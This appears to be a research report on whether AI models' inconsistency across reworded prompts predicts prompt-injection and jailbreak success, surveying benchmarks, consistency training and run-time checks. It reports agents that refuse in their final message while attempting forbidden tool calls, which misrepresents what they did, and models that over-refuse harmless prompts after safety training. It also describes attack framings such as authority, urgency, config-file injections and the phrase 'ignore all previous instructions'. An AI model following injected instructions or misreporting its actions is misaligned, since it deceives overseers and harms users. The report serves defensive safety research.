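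Recent comparisons between models don't clearly favour either argument. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues measured both the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded for 18 models, and the correlation between the two is only 0.07. They also report a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and capability, which isn't statistically significant with 13 models. These figures test the arguments only indirectly, because capability isn't the same as consistency.

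GPT-5's behaviour suggests that each argument is partly right. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but the injections compromised 26.3% of them. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found that the model often treated the injected instructions as a legitimate prerequisite and carried them out alongside the requested work.

*On Task, Off Track* supports the same conclusion. Injections with a fixed goal, chosen without regard to the user's task, succeeded on at most 4.2% of first attempts against any model. Injections aimed at an incorrect result close to the user's task succeeded on 3.4% to 17.0%. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.3 resisted every fixed-goal injection but failed on 16.0% of first attempts when the goal was close to the task. Stable task-following may therefore protect an agent much more against instructions that clearly depart from its task than against ones that seem to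 be part of it.

### Consistently safe, consistently vulnerable

An agent can respond to injections very consistently and still be vulnerable. *GitInject* (2026) describes attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that reviews proposed changes to software. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each of two injected texts and tried each paraphrase in two places. All 20 attempts succeeded when the text was in a configuration file that holds instructions for the agent, and all 20 failed when it was in the description of the proposed change. A test that varied only the wording would therefore have found perfect consistency in both places. The researchers tested only one model and ran each paraphrase once in each place.

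Models can differ just as starkly from one another. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), an injection made GPT-3.5 Turbo drop its task and print a marker word 97% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini, 68% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because variance is low near both 0% and 100%, a measure of inconsistency could make GPT-4.1 mini look almost as good as Claude Haiku 4.5.

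Other injections seem to depend more on chance. In *On Task, Off Track*, the most successful type of attack on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked on 17.0% of first attempts and on 43.4% of tasks within three attempts. If every attempt on every task had an independent 17.0% chance, the second figure would be 42.8%. For GLM-5.3, the observed figure was 41.0% and the predicted one 40.7%. Success was thus spread over many tasks rather than concentrated in a few, which is when repeated attempts help an attacker most. But if the attacker improved the injection between attempts, some of the increase came from that rather than from inconsistency in the agent.

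The exact wording of an injection usually matters little. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) compares injected instructions with a conversational paraphrase and with versions that add phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", using five calls for each. Most rewordings barely changed the attacker's chance of success, and the largest changes were mainly reductions caused by the added phrases. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested a defence that paraphrases the agent's input before the agent reads it. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, this cut attack success by 16.3 points on average but slightly raised it for two of the five models. Explicit warnings against injected instructions cut it by 43.9 points.

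Prompt injections can succeed far more often when the attacker revises them than when their text is fixed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The agents' ranking also changed. GPT-5.5 had a lower rate than Sonnet 5 with fixed injections (0.49% compared with 2.05%) but a much higher one with revised injections (65.23% compared with 30.66%).

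### A proved bound that excludes injections

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the argument that stability protects against attack a mathematical form. Let R be the share of inputs for which no small change alters the model's decision, and let V be the probability that an attack on a random input produces a bad output. Suppose the model never produces bad outputs on unaltered inputs, and every attack is itself a small change. Then

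V ≤ 1 − R

The bound holds because a successful attack turns an acceptable output into a bad one, which changes the decision. The attack is a small change, so it can succeed only on inputs where some small change alters the decision, and these make up a share 1 − R of all inputs. If the model already produces bad outputs on a share β of unaltered inputs, the bound becomes β + 1 − R.

A paraphrase test doesn't measure R directly, because R depends on the worst possible small change to each input. A few dozen paraphrases will miss some unstable inputs. The test will then overestimate R, and the bound calculated from it may be too low.

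The bound also doesn't cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, because they add whole instructions and so aren't small changes. For these, Maloyan hypothesises that vulnerability rises with 1 − R along a curve whose shape has to be fitted to data. The attack experiments can't test this hypothesis, because they estimate robustness as 1 − ASR (attack success rate) instead of measuring stability separately.

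Maloyan did measure stability separately in a small experiment on GPT-4o mini, with 20 prompts, five minor edits to each and no attacks. The full response stayed the same after only 5% of the edits. Using this as an estimate of R would give an upper bound of 95% on attack success, which rules out almost nothing. The 5% is so low because any difference in the text counted as a change of decision. Recording whether an agent takes the same consequential actions would be more useful.

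### Refusing in words while acting

Consistency tests on agents have to examine actions, because an agent can refuse in its reply and still do what it was asked. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance. The harmful requests came from users, often with jailbreaks, so the attacks weren't prompt injections. A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool calls.

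Every scenario ran with three versions of the system prompt. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely.

| Model | Neutral | Told to check | Encouraged to use tools | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
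| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |

These ranges don't measure inconsistency as defined here, because the three system prompts give different instructions and a model should respond to them differently. The test also included a change closer to a rewording, in which some prompts named the tools to use and others only described the goal. With the neutral system prompt, this change reliably affected only GPT-5.2, whose safe rate differed by 10 points between the two.

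Among the five models other than Claude, a larger range doesn't go with a lower safe rate under the neutral prompt. Claude has the smallest range and the highest safe rate under every system prompt, which fits the hypothesis, but its lead comes largely from avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, it called no tool in 74% of runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe in just 11% to 24% of those runs.

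The mismatch between words and actions was largest for GPT-5.2. When encouraged to use tools, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude, the figure was 7%. In some of these runs, the model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on, which is less serious than revealing it but still an unauthorised action. A test based only on the final messages would have counted all 266 runs as refusals.

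### Reframing requests to agents

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) kept the request fixed and varied only how the user introduced it. The test used 52 harmful tasks in Korean, each paired with a harmless one on a related topic. A fixed opening made each request polite, indirect or urgent, cited a superior's authority, or offered to take responsibility. Three Qwen3 models attempted each version three times, with and without tools.

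Without tools, an automatic check found no unsafe responses from any model in any framing. With tools, the share of runs on harmful tasks that broke a safety rule was:

| Framing | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Authority | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgency | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
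| Responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

A consistency test on chat responses would have given all three models a perfect score. Urgency had the highest rate for every model, but its opening also added an instruction to leave procedural checks until later. The agent could also see a label naming the framing. Kim ran further tests without the instruction to delay checks and compared urgency with neutral openings of similar length. The urgent version still had the higher rate for all three models, by 1.9 to 5.1 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

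Using more framings also revealed more weak points. One framing led Qwen3 32B to break a rule on 12 of the 52 tasks, and three others added nine more tasks. But using four framings meant four times as many runs, and Kim didn't test whether repeating one framing 12 times would have found as many weak points.

The harmless tasks allow a rare comparison between a model's consistency on ordinary work and its safety. Qwen3 8B completed between 11.5% and 94.2% of them depending on the framing, by far the widest range of the three models. Yet it broke safety rules least often on harmful tasks, averaging 2.0% compared with 4.8% and 6.1% for the two larger models. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although three models from one family are weak evidence.

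### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured both how consistently agents perform reworded tasks and how often injections divert them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the first in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task and gave them five paraphrases of each. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1−p), so it is the variance used throughout this report on a reversed scale. Consistency was low for all the models, and sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between them. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks. Only a few of their models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were also in the injection competition, so combining the two sets of results wouldn't replace a study that measured both.

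A study could fill this gap by giving each agent 100 ordinary tasks in five wordings, with five runs of each. These 2,500 runs per model would separate the effect of wording from chance. The injection test should use different tasks and include fixed goals, goals close to the user's task, and injections that an attacker revises. Researchers could then check whether adding consistency to the completion rate and the success of fixed injections improves predictions of attack success for new model families.

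Each attacked run also needs a matching run without the attack, because agents often fail by chance. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports 9,449 such pairs. The agent succeeded only without the attack in 29.1% of them, and only with it in 5.5%. The software that connects the model to its tools should stay the same too. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two other agent programs, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since an attack that worked once might also have failed if repeated in the original program.

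The result would help decide between the two arguments about following instructions. Among agents that complete equally many tasks, attackers should divert the more consistent ones more often if the first argument is right, and less often if the second is. Researchers could also check whether injections against a single model succeed more often on tasks where the agent's actions already vary between wordings. This test couldn't replace the comparison between models, because the two can give different results. In the data from Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were compromised more often (a correlation of about 0.50), but within each model the correlation was about zero.

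## Experiments that make models more consistent

Comparisons between models, requests, languages and agents can show that inconsistency and attack success rise together, but not that one causes the other. Thorough safety training, for example, might reduce both. An experiment can test for causation by making a model more consistent and then attacking it again. The attack success rate should fall if inconsistency contributes to vulnerability, and stay about the same if the two only share a cause.

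*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis on training models to answer a question the same way however it is worded, reports a correlation that failed this test. Among the models it compares, those with more similar internal states across different wordings of a question tended to be more accurate on new tasks (an average correlation of 0.38). But training two small models specifically for this similarity made neither more accurate or more consistent, and one lost 4.4 points of accuracy.

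Training that makes a model more consistent on harmful requests usually also makes it refuse more of them, so researchers need to account for the compliance rate, as in comparisons between models.

### Training on pairs of prompts

The usual method, called consistency training, has three steps:

1. Pair a plain prompt with a version that adds something which shouldn't affect the answer.
2. Record the model's own response to the plain prompt.
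3. Train the model to respond to the altered prompt as it did to the plain one.

The model generates its own target responses, so nobody has to write them, and they don't go out of date when the developer changes the safety policy.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the third step. One uses a loss on outputs, which makes each word of the recorded response more probable after the altered prompt. The other uses a loss on internal states:

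loss = average over layers and positions of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h denotes the model's activations during training and h₀ denotes the original model's activations. The average covers only the shared text at the end of both prompts.

In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role-play, adversarial text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept the 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. They then tested five models on other harmful requests, using both jailbreaks from the training and new ones. The table shows results for ClearHarm, one of the two test sets, and the share of 105 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that each model answered.

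| Model | ASR before training | ASR, output loss | ASR, internal-state loss | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered, output loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% | 97.1% | 89.4% |
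| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% | 98.1% | 73.1% |

Training with the output loss greatly reduced attack success in every model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Some other training settings improved safety less but caused less over-refusal. The researchers expect adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data to reduce over-refusal too.

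These results provide little evidence about whether everyday inconsistency causes vulnerability. When a model refuses a plain request but answers the jailbroken version, the attack's success is itself the inconsistency, so reducing one reduces the other by definition. The way the pairs were selected also made every target response a refusal, so the models were in effect learning to refuse jailbreaks.

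Irpan and colleagues also trained three of the models on responses from an older model instead of their own, and the results support this reading. Attack success on ClearHarm still fell, so matching the model's own behaviour was not essential. It fell to 3.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 6.1% for Gemma 3 27B, both lower than with their own responses, and to 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was higher than with its own.

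The models could give similar answers without having similar internal states. In an experiment on sycophancy with Gemma 3 4B, training with the output loss made the model less sycophantic but moved its internal states for the two prompts further apart.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

A model trained on a fixed set of responses may memorise them without learning to resist new attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* describes a method that avoids fixed responses. The model writes a response to the jailbreak, and a frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain request, scores each word of it. Training reduces the average of

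log(word's probability for the model, given the jailbreak) − log(word's probability for the frozen copy, given the plain request)

If the model starts to comply, the copy gives the words it has written a low probability, and training makes the model less likely to write them. The model thus gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each in a role-play jailbreak. For the main test, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts on each of 83 new requests. The table compares the older method, which uses the output loss, with the on-policy method. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

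| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, older method | ASR, on-policy | MATH-500, untrained | MATH-500, older method | MATH-500, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

Both methods had reduced attack success on a fixed set of jailbreaks to between 0% and 4.1%, so the difference between them appeared only under the adaptive attacker. The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b is less impressive because the model then solved only 6.8% of the mathematics problems, which means it had lost most of its ability to help anyone, including attackers. The on-policy method preserved gpt-oss-20b's mathematics score but still lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than 21 points.

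The adaptive attacker was a much harder test than the fixed jailbreaks, but it started with examples of the same role-play jailbreaks that the defended models had trained on. The low success rates therefore show that the models resist new requests and improved role-play jailbreaks, but not how well they would withstand a very different kind of attack.

### Paraphrases or attacks?

Both studies trained models on attacks. To show that consistency under ordinary paraphrase protects against attacks, researchers would have to train a model only on ordinary paraphrases and then test it with jailbreaks.

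*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* covers the first half of that experiment. It describes training four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, with several wordings of each task. For 57% of the model's parameters, at least one wording pushed the value up during training and another pushed it down. Moving each parameter only in the majority direction nearly halved the variance between wordings in the two smaller models, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't help the two larger ones. A loss that penalised different outputs for different wordings made the Llama models more consistent on the tasks and wordings used in training, but not on new ones.

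The thesis's tests covered tasks such as commonsense reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to, and none measured safety. The starting models also had no refusal training, so anyone who wanted to attack the resulting models would first have to train them to refuse. The results show that consistency on one set of wordings may not extend even to other ordinary wordings, so there is less reason to assume that it extends to jailbreaks.

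Paraphrases expose some failures that a single wording misses. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of paraphrased requests, compared with 9.3% in the main translated wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 6.1% and 5.1%. Training on paraphrases could therefore remove some weaknesses, though these gaps are small compared with the effect of a good jailbreak.

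Probability theory predicts the result of one version of the experiment. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying with each harmful request, whatever the wording. A developer records one response to each request and, without removing the harmful responses, trains the model to give the same response to every paraphrase of that request. If the training works perfectly, the model will always comply with about 10% of the requests and never with the rest. Its average compliance rate is unchanged, but an attacker who tries 100 random paraphrases of each request now succeeds on about 10% of requests instead of nearly all of them. A responsible developer would remove the harmful responses before training, but that would also lower the average compliance rate, making the benefit of consistency harder to isolate.

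Researchers could train two copies of the same safety-trained model, one to respond consistently to paraphrases and the other on only one wording of each request, so that both refused plain requests equally often. They would then check that the first copy had a lower flip rate on new paraphrases and that both copies answered the same share of harmless prompts. If the first copy also resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better, its consistency would be the likely reason.

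Another test comes from models that Irpan and colleagues trained to resist sycophancy. They used pairs of exam-style questions in which the altered version included a user's preference for a wrong answer. The pairs contain no harmful requests, so any improvement in the models' resistance to jailbreaks would have to come from a more general kind of consistency.

Even with sycophancy, though, a model can become more resistant to pressure without becoming much more consistent. In the on-policy study, the older method reduced the rate at which Qwen3 8B chose the user's wrong answer from 16.5% to 12.9%. But the model gave the same answer with and without the user's suggestion on 84.6% of questions, barely up from 84.3%.

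### Consistent refusals that attacks still break

Some models refuse almost every plain harmful request but remain easy to jailbreak. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) compared several versions of Qwen2.5 14B. One was trained with an older form of adversarial training, in which a model learns to give a fixed refusal to many attack prompts. Another was trained with the paper's own method, which resembles on-policy consistency training but generates new attacks as the model improves. A third combined the two methods.

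The researchers sampled 100,000 responses from each version to plain harmful requests, and attacked each version with several methods, including optimised ones. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Version of Qwen2.5 14B | Share of the most common response | Requests that succeeded in plain form | Requests that succeeded under at least one attack | Harmless prompts answered |
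|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03% | 29% | 100% | 84% |
| Older adversarial training | 99.66% | 1% | 44% | 50% |
| Self-distillation | 0.01% | 1% | 14% | 31% |
| Both | 99.89% | 0% | 1% | 35% |

After the older training, the model gave one stock response almost every time, yet attacks still succeeded on 44% of requests. The version with both kinds of training was just as repetitive, but attacks succeeded on only 1% of requests. Repeating plain requests would hardly have distinguished the three trained versions, since at most 1% of plain requests ever succeeded. All three versions also refused at least half of the harmless prompts.

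A model can refuse consistently without wording its refusals the same way. The self-distilled model gave 99,981 different responses in 100,000 tries, but it refused as consistently as the model with the stock response. A consistency test that compared the text of the responses would have rated the self-distilled model as highly inconsistent, even though it resisted attacks better.

The stock response also seems to reflect narrow learning. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the older training made refusals with different wording much less likely than in the original model. When they began the response of a model trained this way with the first eight words or word fragments of a compliant answer, it no longer refused outright. It mostly produced nonsense and sometimes complied. The self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases.

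They also proved a result that shows what kind of consistency would protect a model. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's responses to an attack prompt and a frozen copy's responses to the plain request. K measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. Then

difference between the two probabilities of refusing ≤ √(K/2)

If K is 0.02, for example, the probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that responds to an attack almost exactly as its copy responds to the plain request must therefore be almost as likely to refuse. But K must be measured on the attack itself, because a small divergence between ordinary paraphrases does not limit the divergence under attack.

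Over-refusal is a persistent problem with this kind of training. The self-distilled Qwen model refused 68% of harmless prompts that used a word with a second, harmful meaning, such as "kill". In a one-round test on Llama 3 8B, the trained model answered 75.6% of harmless prompts when the training included ordinary requests, and none when it didn't.

Training against one attack can also increase vulnerability to another. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares defences for Llama 2 7B. One defence reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 1% to zero, and reduced the success rate of an attack that optimises text automatically from 58.0% to 19.5%. But it raised the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, from 11.0% to 31.0%. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that training a model to use more refusal-related features could help it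 recognise harm in requests disguised by rewriting.

Training a model on repetitive refusals may create a separate weakness if an attacker can change the model's internal activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied an attack that removes the refusal direction from the activations of a one-billion-parameter model. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, training pushes the activations for many different requests in much the same direction, so removing that direction disables many refusals.

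To test this, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different opening words in the training refusals ranged from 1 to 16, depending on the copy. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused about 60% of the questions. Removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals in the copies trained with more varied openings.

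This is a reason to be careful about training a model to refuse with uniform wording, at least if attackers might obtain its parameters. It doesn't show that varying the openings of refusals protects against jailbreak prompts, and an attacker might overcome that variation by removing several directions. Labunets also considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Looking for disagreement at run time

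Developers can also use consistency without retraining the model. SmoothLLM, introduced in 2023, makes several copies of an incoming prompt, changes each one slightly at random and takes a majority vote over the responses. An attack that depends on exact wording may fail in most of the altered copies, so disagreement among the responses can be a sign of an attack. The method resembles randomised smoothing for image classifiers.

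In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) tested this sign directly. They took 161 harmful prompts, altered between 1% and 25% of each by inserting, replacing or rearranging text, and compared the responses. A standard measure of similarity in meaning couldn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. A measure sensitive to negation, such as the difference between "I can" and "I can't", did better, but the two groups still overlapped. Their final detector therefore compares each response with about 50 typical refusals instead of relying on disagreement between responses to the variants.

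In Sleem and colleagues' tests, a detector based on smoothing caught 98.5% of successful attacks on Gemma 2 9B but only 9.5% of those on Llama 2 7B. Checking for refusal phrases without altering the prompt gave similar results, 93.9% and 12.2%, so much of the difference may come from how the two models word their responses. It doesn't necessarily mean that attacks on Llama were less fragile. Their own detector caught every successful attack on the unaltered prompts for both models, though about a fifth of its alarms were false.

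The success of such checks shows that many attack prompts are fragile, but it doesn't show that inconsistent models are vulnerable. A well-defended model may refuse every paraphrase of a plain harmful request and still give mixed responses to altered copies of a jailbreak that only just works, which the check would flag. A poorly defended model may comply with every altered copy of the same jailbreak, so the check would find no disagreement and miss the attack.

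Majority voting does make a model's decisions more consistent, so its effect on attacks can be calculated. Suppose the system takes nine responses to a prompt, each with the same independent chance of being harmful, and follows the majority:

| Chance that one response is harmful | Chance that the majority is harmful |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 98% |

An attacker with 100 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed 99% of the time without the vote and 0.3% of the time with it. Extra consistency is therefore a strong defence against attacks that rely on occasional lapses, though the vote takes nine times the computation. But the vote also makes a prompt that already works 80% of the time succeed more often.

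An attacker who knows about the vote has a reason to look for prompts that keep working after small changes. Sleem and colleagues tested fixed collections of prompts, so their results don't show how well the check would withstand such a search. *On-Policy Consistency Training* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail once the attacker adapts to them. A run-time check may therefore stop many existing jailbreaks but offer much less protection against new ones designed to pass it.

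## Whether a consistency test can replace part of an attack test

The evidence doesn't show that a consistency test predicts attack success better than the compliance rate does. But the test may still be accurate enough to help testers choose which of several models to attack first, even if it is too weak to certify a model as safe. Its usefulness for a given decision depends on how rare a failure it can detect and how much harm a wrong result would cause.

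### A test with 6,000 responses

A practical test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model can become more consistent simply by refusing more. One design would be:

1. Choose 200 harmful requests, spread over the kinds of harm that matter for the product, and 100 harmless requests that resemble them. Report any copyright requests separately.
2. Write nine rewordings of each request, varying the vocabulary, tone, length and format. With the original, this makes ten wordings.
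3. Before collecting any responses, have two people check that the developer's policy calls for the same decision on all ten. Replace any wording that either person rejects.
4. Send each wording twice, each time in a new conversation, with the system prompt and settings that real users will get.
5. Have a language model at temperature 0 label each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Have people label a few hundred responses too, including many that the judge flagged as harmful.

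A consistency test needs at least two responses per wording to separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. Beyond that, adding new wordings is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

The tester should report the compliance rate P and the inconsistency separately, with partial compliance counted both ways. The share of the variance that lies within requests, W, is easy to calculate from pairs of responses:

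W = D / [2P(1−P)]

D is how often two responses to different wordings of the same request disagree, and 2P(1−P) is how often responses to two randomly chosen requests would disagree. If P is 10%, 2P(1−P) is 18%, and a model with a D of 9% has a W of 50%.

Twenty responses to one request provide less information than one response to each of 20 requests. With a compliance rate of 10%, the standard error could be from 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on how much the requests differ. The tester can estimate a 95% interval by resampling whole requests. They draw 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each request's responses together, then recalculate the compliance rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates gives the interval.

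The consistency test takes 6,000 responses per model. For the same 200 harmful requests, the six attacks that Beyer and colleagues combined would produce about 145,000 prompts, 24 times as many. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. At 600 tokens per prompt and 300 per response, the consistency test would cost about $100 and the attack prompts about $2,400, excluding judging and any computation used for search. Long reasoning would raise both costs.

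Other substitutes are cheaper, however. Sending each of the 200 harmful requests once would cost about $3, and Helm and colleagues could identify a majority of the most vulnerable models using only 50 attack prompts per model. A consistency test is worth the extra cost only if the tester needs to know how compliance varies across paraphrases of the same request, for example to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

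### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in 0.1% of wordings. A tester who tries 30 random rewordings has a 97% chance of seeing only refusals (0.999³⁰). An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how large a risk a clean result leaves open. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

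(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty refusals in a row give an upper limit of about 10%, 300 give about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

Ruling out a successful random attack takes many more trials than the attack itself. For an attacker with N attempts to have at most a 5% chance of success, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, must be below about 0.05/N. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 60N refusals in a row. Confirming protection against 1,000 attempts at one request would take 60,000 consecutive refusals of that request.

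Pooling the results for many requests gives a tighter limit on the average compliance rate, but the limit depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. If all 4,000 responses to the harmful requests are refusals, the upper limits are:

| Average compliance rate for | Number of independent units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same wordings of the same requests | 4,000 responses | 0.075% |
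| New wordings of the same requests | 2,000 wordings | 0.15% |
| New requests of the same kind | 200 requests | 1.5% |

The last two limits allow for the worst case, in which each wording or request either always succeeds or never does. Even if the model refuses a request all 20 times, that result is compatible with a compliance rate of up to 14% for that request. None of these limits applies to optimised attacks.

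### Repeating prompts a hundred times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tried a related test that repeats each prompt without rewording it. The test is named after accelerated stress testing in engineering, where manufacturers expose electronics to heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. It used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses, and Broadwater checked 100 of the labels by hand.

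Failure rates depended heavily on the definition of failure. These are the results for two of the models at temperature 0, with 9,000 responses each:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| A harmful answer or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Under the middle definition, a safe but helpful response would count as a failure, because the judge's instructions required an explicit refusal of any harmful request. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give general, harmless answers of this kind.

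Broadwater argues that ordinary benchmarks hide such differences because they sample each prompt only a few times. With three responses per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS had almost equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. But taking more samples makes an average more precise without changing its expected value. Applying the same scoring rule to the labels from 100 responses per prompt gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. Chance is very unlikely to explain a drop as large as Gemma's, so the two stages probably differed in something besides the number of samples, such as how the judge scored the responses. The study therefore doesn't show that repetition reveals a higher average failure rate. Repetition does show which prompts fail only occasionally, and for every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record after more tries.

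Estimates of the average failure rate changed little beyond 20 to 50 responses per prompt, so that range is a useful guide for setting a budget. But even after 50 responses without a failure, the upper limit on a single prompt's failure rate is still 6%. Broadwater also warns that repeated responses may not be fully independent, for instance because they share server conditions. The true uncertainty would then be larger than the formulas give.

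### Which decisions it could support

The safest use of a consistency test is to choose which models to attack first. If every model eventually gets an attack test, a wrong order only delays the discovery of a weakness. The compliance rate is already good enough for this, at least across a wide range of models. Inconsistency could help to separate models with similar compliance rates, especially if the main concern is an attacker who keeps trying random variants.

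A consistency test also works well for detecting changes in refusals between versions of a model. Suppose the compliance rate rises from 2% to 3%. If the tester sends 200 requests once to each version, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 1.6 points, so chance could easily hide the rise. If the tester sends both versions the same 20 prompts for each request, the standard error is at most 0.35 points. The tester should keep the requests for which the old version refused some prompts and complied with others, at least if both versions come from the same pretraining run.

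A false alarm takes some time to investigate, but a missed regression can reach users. Stable refusals also don't guarantee stable resistance to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single harmful requests than Opus 5 did, mainly when asked about illegal substances. In conversations over several turns, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer that tested only single requests would have missed the changes in longer conversations.

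A product's refusals can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Two wordings of the same request could therefore get answers from different models, so the tester should record which model responded. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. If so, a product can block far fewer requests without becoming easier to attack.

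Choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, is riskier because the best score may be partly due to chance. Suppose 12 checkpoints each have a 2% chance of complying with any request, and a developer sends each of them 200 requests once. The lowest compliance rate among them will average about 0.6%, though the checkpoint with that rate is no safer than the rest. Retesting it on new requests would correct this error. A more serious risk is choosing a checkpoint that refuses consistently but has gained no resistance to attack. The evidence supports using a consistency test to discard poor checkpoints, but the final choice should also depend on an attack test and on how many harmless requests each checkpoint answers.

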